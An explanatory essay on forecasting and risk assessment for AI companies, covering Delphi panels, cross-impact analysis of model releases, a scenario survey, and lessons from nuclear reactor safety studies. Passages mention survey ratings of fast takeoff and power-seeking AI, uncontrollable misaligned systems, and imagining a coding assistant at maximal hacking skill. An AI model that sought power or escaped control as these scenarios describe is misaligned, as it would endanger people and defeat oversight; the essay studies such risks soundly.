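The main review of the early evidence, Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), compared Delphi with "statistical groups", in which people answer once, alone, and a researcher combines the results. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Compared with groups that simply discussed the question, Delphi was more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. There was no consistent evidence that it outperformed other structured group methods.

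Delphi's record against simple averaging is unlikely to be luck. If the two methods were equally good, Delphi would win at least 12 of 14 decided studies less than 1% of the time. The evidence that Delphi beats ordinary meetings is weaker, because it would win at least five of six studies about 11% of the time even if the two were equally good. These counts also don't show how large the wins were, and a company might not want to spend a month on a slightly better estimate.

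Most of these studies took place in laboratories, and Rowe and Wright warned that the laboratory versions of Delphi differed from the original idea in important ways, such as how much the panellists knew and what feedback they received. They thought a Delphi that followed the ideal specifications might do better. According to the *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, there were few validation studies, and they often left out the relevant conditions, so it is hard to tell when Delphi is most useful.

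The laboratory evidence mostly concerns known quantities and the near future. Koessler and Schuett found what seemed to be the only study of longer periods, a follow-up by Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) of a panel's forecasts about the US mental health profession. Over 30 years, the panel correctly predicted whether an event would happen for 14 of 18 scenarios, and its timing for those 14 was accurate to within about one to five years.

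A score of 14 out of 18 is impressive only if the questions were hard. The facilitators had proposed the scenarios, and if they mostly chose trends already under way, a panel could have scored well by answering "yes" to everything.

A second follow-up suggests that this is a real concern. *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy* (Finley and Parente, 2019) revisited a 1987 poll in which 50 licensed professionals had judged 31 scenarios about the treatment of people with brain injuries and similar conditions. Finley and Parente checked national databases to see which scenarios had come true, and asked 12 other professionals when those scenarios had come true. The panel was right about 80% of the time, but it had a significant bias towards predicting things that never happened. Parente had also run the original poll, so this was not an independent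 check.

Other follow-ups are less encouraging, and Koessler and Schuett seem to have missed them. In *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977), researchers asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions. The forecasts were too optimistic, many contributors were thoroughly disillusioned with the project, and the review cast considerable doubt on the value of the original study. In *Validity of foresight derived from the evaluation of past activities in Japan*, Yokoo and Okuwada (2012) compared old Japanese Delphi surveys with what had happened since. They concluded that the surveys were useful for suggesting the direction of technological development in the distant future, though their effectiveness varied.

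An AI company usually needs forecasts that are calibrated as well as right about direction. If a panel is calibrated, events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Counting correct yes-or-no answers is a poor test of calibration, especially for rare events. Suppose a panel gives each of 18 independent disasters a 2% chance when the true chance is 10%. There is a 15% chance that none of them will happen, and the panel will then look excellent even though it underestimated every risk fivefold.

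The Delphi technique seems better suited to predicting how competitors will react over the next few months than to estimating the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe. A company can ask dozens of questions about competitors, see the answers within a year and learn which of its forecasters to trust. Koessler and Schuett accept that forecasting unprecedented events is especially hard and advise companies not to take the results at face value. They recommend that companies bring in outside forecasters with strong track records, much as OpenAI did.

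### What outside forecasters need to know

Outside forecasters often need information that a company wants to keep secret. They would like to know a model's launch date, its price and how it compares with models already on sale to predict how competitors will react to the launch. Koessler and Schuett also suggest using Delphi before training to predict which dangerous abilities a model will develop. The experts would need details of the model's design, training data and computing power, which are among a company's most valuable secrets.

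The company can ask the experts to sign non-disclosure agreements, but some will refuse, and it may still not trust the rest with its most sensitive information. The people who know most about how a competitor will behave may also work for that competitor. A leak could cause the harm the exercise was meant to prevent, since a competitor that learns of a launch date early can hurry to beat it.

Using only employees would avoid leaks, but employees may be biased because they own shares in the company or have spent two years building the model. Delphi relies on experts sharing their reasons, and on a panel that includes outsiders, employees can't share reasons based on secret test results. Even without a name attached, a reason reveals who wrote it if only one person could have known it.

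One way round this is to ask outsiders conditional questions, so that they don't need to see the new model's test results and employees don't need to guess what the competitor will do. Suppose the outsiders give a 30% chance that the competitor will cut its tests short if the new model is clearly better than the competitor's, and a 5% chance if it is only about as good. Employees who have seen the test results put the chance that it is clearly better at 80%. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%.

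The weakness is that the company supplies the 80%. If its staff said 40% instead, the estimate would fall to 15%, which would just meet the limit in the earlier example. Someone independent would need to see the evidence behind that figure, and companies do sometimes allow this. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic shared a nonpublic document that included an internal review of its risk report and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. A company can more easily trust one reviewer with such material than a panel of 20, and the reviewer could check the company's figure before the panel's answers go into the calculation.

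## Cross-impact analysis before a release decision

A Delphi panel usually answers its questions one at a time, but many events that matter for a release influence each other. For example, a competitor that raises more money can launch sooner, and an early launch may help it raise more money. In cross-impact analysis, experts estimate how likely each event is and how its probability would change if each of the others happened. A computer then calculates what these estimates imply together.

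Koessler and Schuett encourage AI companies to use cross-impact analysis before particularly important decisions, such as the release of a new model. They suggest that a company start with a group of its own experts and existing software. If this proves useful, the company can bring in outside experts, or pay a research organisation or consultancy for a more thorough analysis. They also recommend asking for probabilities instead of ratings on a scale such as −3 to 3.

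The main example is a company planning its strategy for the next year or more. The events it considers include other AI companies releasing models, existing companies seeking investment and people founding new companies. Once experts have estimated how these events affect each other, the company can test how releasing its own model would affect the other events.

### From a promotional game to a computer program

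Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis in 1966. Gordon recalls in *Cross-Impact Method* (1994) that they first applied it in *Future*, a game the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away to mark its 100th anniversary. Each card described a future event and its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the probabilities of other events. Players could also "invest" in an event they wanted, but sometimes the best strategy was to invest in a different event that would make the desired one more likely.

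In 1968 Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, wrote a program at the University of California, Los Angeles, that played almost exactly this game many times, drawing new random values each time, and counted how often each event happened. This technique is called Monte Carlo simulation. Analysts later applied versions of cross-impact analysis to air traffic in Paris, nuclear power and the Canadian timber industry, and the CIA used it to study the future of Rhodesia.

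### Choosing the events and asking the questions

The organisers first draw up a list of events by reading the literature and interviewing experts. They then merge events that are nearly the same and drop those that matter little. Most studies use between 10 and 40 events. The choice of events matters because the analysis leaves out the influence of anything not on the list.

Experts then estimate the probability that each event will happen by a certain date. Next, for every pair of events, they estimate the new probability of one if the other happens.

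The initial probabilities can mean two things. An expert who gives a 30% chance that a competitor will rush out a new model this year may mean 30% if nothing else on the list happens, or 30% with everything taken into account, including the possibility that the company releases its own model. The difference can be large. If the company is 50% likely to release, and a release would raise the chance of a rushed launch from 30% to 70%, the chance with everything taken into account is 50%. The organisers therefore need to tell the experts which figure they want.

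Gordon prefers to have experts take everything into account when they estimate the initial probabilities, and says analysts often do it this way. This lets the organisers check those probabilities against the answers about pairs of events.

### Checking the answers for contradictions

Suppose event A is that a competitor raises new funding this year, and event B is that it releases a major new model this year. An expert gives A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.4, and says that B would have a probability of 0.9 if A happened. The overall probability of B has to be an average of its probability with A and its probability without A, weighted by how likely A is:

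P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

0.4 = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × P(B given not A)

P(B given not A) = (0.4 − 0.45) / 0.5 = −0.1

A probability can't be negative, so the three answers can't all be right. In 100 imagined futures, the competitor raises funding in 50 and releases a model in 45 of those 50. But the expert also said it releases a model in only 40 of the 100.

The expert can fix this by raising the probability of B to at least 0.45, lowering the probability of A to about 0.44 or less, or lowering the probability of B given A to 0.8 or less. A program can find the contradiction, but Gordon leaves the correction to the participants. He regards what they learn from making it as one of the main benefits of the method.

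The general rule for the permitted range is:

[P(B) − 1 + P(A)] / P(A) ≤ P(B given A) ≤ P(B) / P(A)

A negative lower limit becomes 0, and an upper limit above 1 becomes 1. In this example, the range is 0 to 0.8. An expert who lowers the answer to exactly 0.8 passes the check, but implies that the competitor will never release a model without new funding. Few people would believe that, so it helps to ask for the probability of B without A as well. If the expert answers 0.2 and still believes the 0.9, the overall probability of B should be 0.55, and the original 0.4 was too low.

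Answers can pass this check and still contradict each other, as they do in Gordon's example about the chemical industry. A sixfold growth in the use of plastics has a probability of 15%, and more government intervention in innovation has a probability of 20%. If the use of plastics grows that much, intervention becomes 30% likely. If the government intervenes, the growth in plastics becomes only 10% likely. Both answers are within the permitted range, but the first implies a 4.5% chance that both events happen (0.15 × 0.30), and the second implies a 2% chance (0.20 × 0.10).

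In *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, Jackson and Lawton (1976) set out requirements that a set of probabilities must meet and expressed misgivings about how analysts were using the method.

The answers about plastics do make sense as statements about causes, since more plastic leads to more demand for regulation, and more regulation holds back plastic. Ordinary conditional probabilities can't run in opposite directions like this, because if learning A raises the probability of B, learning B must also raise the probability of A. Experts who are asked for "the new probability" may be thinking of either a causal effect or a conditional probability.

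Koessler and Schuett write that cross-impact analysis establishes correlations, whereas causal mapping determines causal influences. But a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the release would cause. Suppose a new type of chip lets the company and its competitor finish their models at about the same time. The company's release is then a sign that the competitor will launch soon, but waiting would not prevent that launch. To learn about causes, the organisers could ask what would happen if managers decided tomorrow to release the model, and what would happen if they decided tomorrow to wait six months.

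### A worked release decision

Suppose a company's experts believe that releasing its model would raise the chance of a competitor's rushed launch from 0.3 to 0.7. They put the chance of a serious incident within a year at 0.2 if the rushed launch happens and 0.05 if it doesn't. The risk of an incident is then:

With release: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.155

Without release: 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.095

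Releasing the model raises the risk of an incident from 9.5% to 15.5%. Release adds 0.4 to the chance of a rushed launch, and a rushed launch adds 0.15 to the chance of an incident, so the increase is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06, or six percentage points.

The calculation assumes that the release affects the chance of an incident only through the competitor, which is rarely quite true. The company's own model could also cause an incident. If it adds an independent 2% chance, the risk with release is about 17%. The release could also reduce the risk, for example if people use the model to find and repair security holes. If it lowers the chance of an incident to 0.15 with a rushed launch and 0.03 without one, the risk with release is 11.4%. A company that leaves out these direct effects could therefore underestimate or overestimate the risk.

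To see which estimates matter most, analysts change one at a time and repeat the calculation, which is called sensitivity testing.

| Change to the estimates | Risk with release | Risk without release | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 9.5% | 6 points |
| Release raises the chance of a rushed launch to 50%, not 70% | 12.5% | 9.5% | 3 points |
| A rushed launch leads to an incident 10% of the time, not 20% | 8.5% | 6.5% | 2 points |
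| Without a rushed launch, the chance of an incident is 10%, not 5% | 17% | 13% | 4 points |

The last row has the highest risks but not the largest increase. It would most worry managers who want to keep the total risk below a limit. To judge how much harm the release itself would do, managers should look at the increase.

### What the simulation adds

With three events, anyone can do this calculation by hand. Ten events can happen or fail to happen in 1,024 combinations, and 40 events in more than a trillion. The events can also form loops, such as the one between funding and launches. Gordon therefore uses a simulation with these steps:

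1. The program picks an event at random.
2. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is lower than the event's current probability, the event happens.
3. It adjusts the odds of the other events, depending on whether this one happened.
4. It repeats these steps until it has decided every event, which completes one play.
5. It runs many plays and counts how often each event happens.

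The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. When the chance of a rushed launch rises from 30% to 70%, its odds rise from 0.43 to 2.33, so the program multiplies the odds by about 5.4. Using odds lets the program combine several influences on one event without pushing its probability above 100%.

The random order in the first step can distort the results. In the chemical example, the experts say that more government intervention would raise the chance of declining returns on conventional research from 20% to 40%. But when Gordon makes the intervention certain and reruns the simulation, the chance rises only to 29%.

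The order of events seems to explain this. In about half of the plays, the program determines the outcome for research returns before it reaches the intervention, which then comes too late to affect them. The simulated result is almost exactly 30%, the average of the experts' 20% and 40%. The other three events in this test also fall about halfway between the experts' two figures.

A company that ran its release through the same program would get a chance of about 50% for the competitor's rushed launch, although its experts had said 70%. The analysis would make the release look safer than the experts think it is. To prevent this, the program should settle the release at the start of every play, before any event that could be a reaction to it.

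The method also considers only pairs of events. A rushed launch might, for example, be dangerous only if the competitor has also just lost its security team. To capture this, the organisers would have to ask about every event given each pair of the others, which for ten events means 360 more questions. Gordon acknowledges that such three-way effects may be the important ones, but says that including them would make collecting the judgements far more complex.

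### Rare events in a simulation

Koessler and Schuett warn, citing the standard IEC 31010, that Monte Carlo simulations focus on the most likely scenarios and may neglect extreme outcomes such as catastrophes. Running more plays easily solves part of this problem. A disaster with a probability of one in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation with 1,000 plays, but it will appear about 100 times in one with a million. For some questions, a company may be able to replace the simulation with limits that Jackson and Lawton worked out on the probability of several events happening together.

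Summarising the results is a harder problem. In 1972 Murray Turoff, another early developer of the method, generated scenarios by assuming that every event with a probability of at least 0.5 happened and every other event did not. In the worked decision, this rule would produce one scenario with a rushed launch and one without, and neither would include a serious incident. The scenarios would therefore omit the difference between 9.5% and 15.5%, which was the reason for doing the analysis.

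Even the most likely scenario may be improbable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a dispute about detailed scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which traces a specific path from current AI systems to ones that improve themselves. Supporters of such scenarios think they force critics to say which steps they find implausible. Sceptics reply that a scenario can be implausible even if each step is plausible. If a scenario has ten steps, and each is 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, the scenario has a probability of about 11%. Companies should therefore look at how often an incident happens across all the plays, not whether it happens in the most common one.

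Running more plays will not help if an important event is missing from the list, or if the experts have given a disaster a probability of zero.

### The number of questions and the lack of evidence

For n events, there are n² − n questions about pairs, or 90 for 10 events and 1,560 for 40. At two minutes each, an expert would need three hours for the smaller set and 52 for the larger. Gordon writes that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". Koessler and Schuett estimate that the whole exercise can take up to several months, depending on the software and the number of experts and events.

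*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) proposes having a single AI model play five experts from different fields, who discuss each pair and agree on a score. This saves people time on a tedious task, but the simulated experts are likely to share the model's mistakes.

Cross-impact analysis would be worth the effort if it made forecasts more accurate, but nobody seems to have shown that it does. In 1994 Gordon called it "unproved" that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than ordinary ones. Almost 30 years later, Koessler and Schuett found theoretical arguments for its accuracy but no empirical studies.

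The theoretical arguments for cross-impact analysis are that it removes contradictions and makes forecasters consider influences they might have ignored. Both are reasonable, but consistent answers can still be wrong. For example, an expert who thinks a rushed launch has no effect on safety can fill in the whole matrix without contradiction.

The method's accuracy would not be hard to test. An AI company could pick ten events that will be settled within a year, such as competitors' launches and funding rounds. One group of experts would estimate the ten probabilities directly, and another would carry out the full cross-impact analysis. At the end of the year, the company could compare their scores, and a few such rounds would give it some idea whether the 90 extra questions were worth asking. Until someone does this, the best reasons to use the method are that it exposes contradictions and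 shows which estimates a decision depends on.

### Employees first, outsiders later

Employees know when the model will be ready, and they can discuss confidential test results. They can also find out fairly quickly whether the questions make sense. Koessler and Schuett recommend workshops with people from different parts of a company. Such workshops suit cross-impact analysis well because different people know about different pairs of events. A salesperson may know how customers would respond to a competitor's launch, and a security engineer may know how a rushed launch could lead to an incident.

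The employees' financial interest in the release could bias their probabilities, but outsiders can correct those later by giving their own. Omissions from the list of events are harder for outsiders to correct. If employees never thought to include "a government restricts access to the model", outsiders who later fill in the matrix will not be asked about it. The company could avoid this by showing the list to a few outsiders before anyone estimates probabilities.

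It is also unclear who decides whether the internal analysis has proved "useful". If the employees estimate that the release would add one percentage point to the risk of an incident, managers may see no need to ask anyone else. If the estimate is six points, managers may dismiss the method as too speculative. Either way, the outsiders never get involved. A company could prevent this by deciding in advance what result would lead it to consult them.

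One big advantage of doing the internal stage first is that sensitivity testing can show what to ask the outsiders. If 85 of the 90 answers about pairs barely change the estimated risk of an incident, the outsiders need to answer only the other five. That could take days instead of months, and the company would have to reveal much less.

The outsiders should answer before they see the employees' figures, so the two sets of estimates are independent. Suppose they think the release would raise the chance of a rushed launch only to 0.4, not 0.7. The risk with release is then 11%, and the increase is 1.5 points instead of six. Managers should see both results and the reasons for the difference, because an average would hide the disagreement.

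A research organisation or consultancy would bring experience with the method, which few AI companies have. But the AI company would still choose and pay the organisation, and would probably decide which question to ask. The time required is also a problem if the launch is only six weeks away. A company could save time by keeping one matrix and updating it for each release, since many of the events would stay the same.

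### A survey about the future of AI

Koessler and Schuett cite *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) as an example of cross-impact analysis applied to AI. The researchers divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as the speed of progress and the strength of international governance, with three or four possible conditions for each. The 47 conditions could combine in more than 15 million ways.

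The researchers collected 79 surveys about how likely the conditions were and 42 about how much impact they would have. The respondents included staff at AI companies, academics, risk analysts and people from online AI safety forums. Many found the questions about impact harder to answer with confidence, which may be why fewer completed them. Respondents with only basic knowledge of the field gave much more scattered answers than the others.

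Respondents gave the highest impact score, 88 out of 100, to a "fast takeoff", in which an AI system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within minutes, hours or days. They rated its likelihood at 45. AI systems that seek influence or power scored 84 for impact and 65 for likelihood. The researchers then used a clustering algorithm to derive four futures.

| Future | What happens | When advanced AI arrives | Main dangers |
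|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Countries turn inward and AI progresses slowly | After more than 40 years | Misuse, especially cyberattacks |
| Accelerating Change | Technology companies become more powerful than states | In 20 to 40 years | Change that is too fast for institutions to manage |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many limited AI systems interact across networks | In 20 to 40 years | Systems with the wrong goals that nobody can rein in |
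| Emergence | A sudden leap happens outside the West during an arms race | Within 20 years | System failures and AI that seeks power |

The researchers judged Emergence to be the least likely of the four but the one with the most serious consequences.

Their method, which they call general morphological analysis, differs from cross-impact analysis because they never asked how one condition would change the probability of another. They told respondents to judge each condition independently, then averaged the scores for pairs of conditions. For example, AI with human-level ability had a likelihood of 0.51, and a transition driven by competition between governments and companies had 0.55, so the pair received 0.53.

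An average like this can't be the probability that both events happen. That probability can't be higher than the probability of the less likely event, which is 0.51 here, and it would be 0.28 if the two were independent. The scores may be useful for sorting scenarios, but they are a poor guide to how likely a scenario is.

Kilian and colleagues also report correlations between the dimensions and conditions, such as a strong negative one between a fast takeoff and advanced AI taking more than 40 years to arrive. But these correlations come from patterns in the scores, and the algorithm that produced the four futures grouped pairs with similar scores. Two conditions can therefore end up in the same future because people rated them alike, even if nobody thinks one would lead to the other.

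As intended, the study offers a broad range of futures for a company to think about. It provides no evidence on whether cross-impact analysis works for AI, and none of its 47 conditions is a particular company's decision to release a model.

### Probabilities or ratings

The survey also shows how turning words into numbers can go wrong. An invitation to what appears to be the same survey, *Scenario mapping advanced AI risk request for participation*, asked people to rate each condition from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely". It said the ratings would typically take less than ten minutes, or about 13 seconds per condition, and that the project was not a forecast.

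Kilian and colleagues nevertheless report some of the results as percentages. They give the likelihood that advanced AI will arrive as 42% for the next 20 years, 66% for 20 to 40 years and 43% for later than that. These periods hardly overlap, so the probabilities should add up to about 100% at most, but they add up to 151%. Asking for probabilities that summed to 100% would have made respondents decide which period they thought most likely and by how much.

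Words can also mean different things to different people. In Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, but a reader who doesn't know this might take it to mean 75%. Experts on a panel also have to guess what a colleague means by "likely" unless someone has defined it.

Probabilities are also preferable in cross-impact analysis because the calculations need them. Suppose experts rate the effect of the release on the competitor as +2 and the effect of the competitor's launch on the chance of an incident as +2. Nobody can tell from these ratings whether the release adds six percentage points to the risk or half a point, or check whether they contradict the initial probabilities.

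Some versions of the method use ratings instead of probabilities. The simulated panel of five experts, for instance, scores how strongly one development supports or hinders another, and analysts use the scores to find combinations of developments that fit together. These scores may be enough for exploring possible futures, but they don't give the risk of an incident with and without a release. A company that follows Koessler and Schuett's advice should therefore check that its software accepts probabilities.

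Gipiškis and colleagues describe a compromise in which each level on a scale stands for a range of probabilities. In their example, level 1 means less than 1% and level 5 means more than 90%. This removes the ambiguity of words but can hide important differences. If level 2 covered 1% to 20%, the risk in the worked decision would be level 2 with or without the release. They also suggest qualitative assessment where measurement is not feasible, which is sensible for questions like how a new kind of AI might change public trust.

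The main worry about numbers is that they look more precise than they are. A figure of 15.5% looks like a measurement, but it may come from three people's guesses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, states that its probabilities summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated real-world frequencies. It also warns that the harms described at the same severity level may not be equivalent. "Authoritarian lock-in", for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million deaths at the same level. If experts have different events in mind, asking for exact probabilities won't make their answers comparable.

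Planners have disagreed for decades about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) reports that a team at General Electric assigned intuitive probabilities to its four scenarios for the American consumer market in the 1970s, while a team at Shell assigned none to its two scenarios for the oil industry. Shell's team made scenario planning famous, but its scenarios described alternative states of the world decades ahead. A company choosing between releasing a model now and waiting six months needs to know how much difference the choice makes.

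A company can be open about its uncertainty by using ranges. Suppose the experts in the worked decision are unsure of all four estimates:

- With a release, the chance of a rushed launch is between 50% and 85%.
- Without a release, it is between 20% and 40%.
- With a rushed launch, the chance of an incident is between 10% and 30%.
- Without a rushed launch, it is between 3% and 8%.

The risk of an incident is then between 6.5% and 27% with the release, and between 4% and 17% without it. Although these ranges overlap a lot, the release always increases the risk when the same values are used on both sides, by at least 0.2 percentage points and at most about 18. The values should match because the chance of an incident after a rushed launch, whatever it is, doesn't depend on whether the company releases its model. The experts agree that the release increases the risk but are very unsure by how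 much, and neither the single figure of six points nor a rating of +2 would have shown that uncertainty.

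## From reactor safety studies to risk assessment for AI models

Nuclear engineers also had to estimate the probability of something that had never happened. By 1975, about 50 commercial reactors were running in the United States and none had ever melted its fuel, so engineers had no past meltdowns on which to base an estimate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published one that year in its *Reactor Safety Study*, which is now a standard precedent for proposals that AI companies should estimate the probability of catastrophes. Within four years, the NRC had withdrawn its endorsement of the study's summary, and a reactor had partly melted down.

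Earlier attempts to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident had gone badly. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that when government researchers asked experts for a figure in the 1950s, some refused outright, because giving one would imply that the probability could be known. In the 1960s a contractor put it at between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion a year. At the lower probability, a reactor would run for an average of about 700,000 times the age of the universe before its first major accident. Officials recognised that this was absurdly optimistic. They blamed failures that share a cause, because nobody knew how to estimate how likely such failures were.

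### Event trees and fault trees

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the new study, which took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. Wellock writes in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that Rasmussen planned to combine fault trees with more powerful computers and a growing body of data from working reactors.

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. If a cooling pipe breaks and the emergency cooling works, the fuel stays intact. If the emergency cooling fails, the fuel melts, and the outcome depends on whether the building around the reactor holds the radioactive material in. The probabilities in this table are invented and based on an assumed rate of one broken pipe per reactor every 1,000 years.

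| Emergency cooling | Building | Result | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works (0.9989) | Not needed | No melt | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Fails (0.0011) | Holds (0.9) | Melt, small release | About 1 in 1 million |
| Fails (0.0011) | Fails early (0.1) | Melt, large release | About 1 in 9 million |

The 0.0011 comes from a fault tree, which works in the opposite direction. The analyst writes the failure at the top and asks which smaller failures could combine to produce it. Suppose the emergency cooling has two electric pumps and needs only one of them. The cooling then fails if the power fails or if both pumps fail. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of failures that must happen together, so if each pump fails one time in 100, both fail one time in 10,000. The analyst then adds the probabilities of the different ways the cooling can fail, which works as long as they are small. If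 the power fails one time in 1,000, the total is 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011.

Engineers can therefore estimate how often a whole system fails without seeing it fail, if they have failure records for its pumps, valves and power lines. Rasmussen's team also included estimates of how often operators and maintenance crews make mistakes.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the pumps fail independently. Suppose one pump failure in ten happens because a mechanic has serviced both pumps wrongly. Both pumps then fail about one time in 1,000, ten times the rate calculated from the tree, and the cooling as a whole fails about twice as often as calculated. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The automated checker and its monitoring team posed a similar problem.

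Rasmussen's team estimated that each reactor had a one-in-20,000 chance per year of a core melt, in which the reactor's fuel melts. For the 100 reactors then expected by about 1980, that meant a one-in-200 chance each year. The team thought most melts would kill nobody. It worked through 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population. From these it estimated that the chance of an accident killing 1,000 people or more was one in a million each year across the 100 reactors, which it said was about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many Americans.

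### The 1978 review

The study's summary gave these probabilities an uncertainty of roughly a factor of five in either direction. Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC set up a review group of seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. They were certain that the error bands were too narrow, but couldn't say by how much.

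The study dealt inadequately with common causes (single events that disable several systems at once) and may have omitted some accidents, which made reactors look safer. But the team had also often chosen cautious values where it was unsure, as regulators do, and had given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, which made reactors look more dangerous. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in March 1975 illustrates both problems. It disabled many systems at once by damaging more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety, but the operators made emergency repairs to the equipment they needed to shut the reactor down.

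The width of the uncertainty band matters to anyone deciding how many reactors to build. If the true rate of core melts is within a factor of five of one in 20,000 per reactor per year, then 100 reactors will have at most about one every 40 years. If the factor is 50, they could have one every four years.

Lewis and colleagues nevertheless thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They accepted "credible subjective probabilities" from people with enough technical expertise. Where data were lacking, they advised analysts to map the possible accidents, state the limits of their knowledge and give at most upper and lower bounds. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already established.

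The group was harsher about how the team had presented its work. The full report was so hard to follow that outsiders struggled to trace a calculation through it. According to the NRC, the group also found that Rasmussen's staff had sometimes ignored or evaded critics' good points. The executive summary, by far the most widely read part, did not emphasise the uncertainty enough. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short official history, adds that some officials had wanted to prove reactors safe by comparing meltdowns with other catastrophes. Lewis said in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed the team had greatly understated the uncertainty.

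In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and warned against using absolute values of risk uncritically.

### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Pumps in a secondary cooling loop had failed, and the backup pumps did not work because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, but the control panel showed that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve, and the operators, misled by their instruments, turned off pumps that the reactor needed.

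Rasmussen's team had anticipated some of this. They found that small leaks, like the one through the valve, were an important source of risk, whereas engineers had previously worried mainly about large breaks in the cooling system. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's priorities did not adequately reflect this finding. The team was also right that a reactor could suffer severe core damage without a large release.

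But according to Bartel, the team had not identified a sequence in which operators misread a meter and turned off the pumps. (STPA is meant to find problems like misleading feedback.) The team had studied only two reactors in detail, neither of the same design as the one at Three Mile Island.

The accident is also evidence about the figure of one in 20,000. US reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years when the study was done and roughly 400 when the accident happened. If the study's figure was right, the chance of at least one core melt in 400 reactor-years was about 2%, or about 10% if the true rate was at the top of the study's stated range.

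Some people in the industry thought the study had been too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* examined the 1978 review alongside work by the Electric Power Research Institute, which represents the industry. It concluded that the study's error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13 and that its mean was most likely 12 times too high. If the mean was that much too high for core melts, the chance of having one by March 1979 was less than 0.2%. The accident at Three Mile Island that month makes it harder to believe that the study exaggerated the risk so much, though one accident can't settle the matter and the melted fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel.

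### Expert panels and the case for expert probabilities

The NRC's next major study, published in 1990 and usually called NUREG-1150, covered five plants and drew on 15 more years of research and operation. For questions that data and computer models did not settle, the organisers turned to panels of specialists. They trained the specialists to express their uncertainty as probabilities and had them study and discuss the evidence. They then questioned each one separately and averaged the answers with equal weights. Unlike members of a classical Delphi panel, the specialists met face to face. The NRC also took peer review more seriously this time, forming a special committee of American and foreign experts in June 1989 to check the methods and conclusions.

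Bartel reports that the results were similar to those of 1975 but showed the plants to be safer. In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using probabilistic risk assessment, the general name for this kind of analysis, more widely in regulation while keeping its older design rules. Robert Budnitz, who had served in Lewis's group, later said that the 1975 study had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right".

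The agreement between the two calculations is some evidence that the earlier study was right, but agreement with a count of accidents would be stronger evidence. NUREG-1150 followed the earlier study's approach and could have repeated some of its mistakes.

Reactor safety studies did best at comparing risks. The 1975 study showed engineers that they had worried too much about large breaks and too little about small ones, which proved useful even though the absolute figures were shaky. The analysts were much worse at judging how uncertain their estimates were, so an AI company should expect its experts' ranges to be too narrow. It could test the experts on questions with known answers before relying on their estimates.

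Reactor analysts could also take many of their probabilities from the records of pumps, valves and maintenance crews, and use expert judgement to fill the gaps. AI companies lack comparable records, so nearly every number in an assessment of a new model may be a judgement. The success of the reactor studies is therefore only modest evidence that the same approach will work for AI.

### A version for AI systems

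*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for applying these ideas to AI and includes a spreadsheet for working through it. Assessors first record which system and version they are examining, how much access they have to it, and the period their probabilities will cover, such as one year or five. They also choose how detailed the assessment will be, since a full one takes a lot of time and expertise.

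They then look for hazards under four headings:

- Capabilities are what the system can do, such as making plans or writing code.
- Domain knowledge is what it knows, for example about viruses or the weaknesses of computer networks.
- Affordances are what its surroundings let it do, such as using the internet or reading a company's files.
- Impact domains are the people and things that could suffer, from one person's privacy to an ecosystem.

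For each item under these headings, the assessors hold everything else fixed and ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. For a coding assistant, the assessors might first imagine that it became as skilled at hacking as it plausibly could, with no more access than it has today. Then they might imagine that a customer connected the assistant to a hospital's network, with its skill unchanged.

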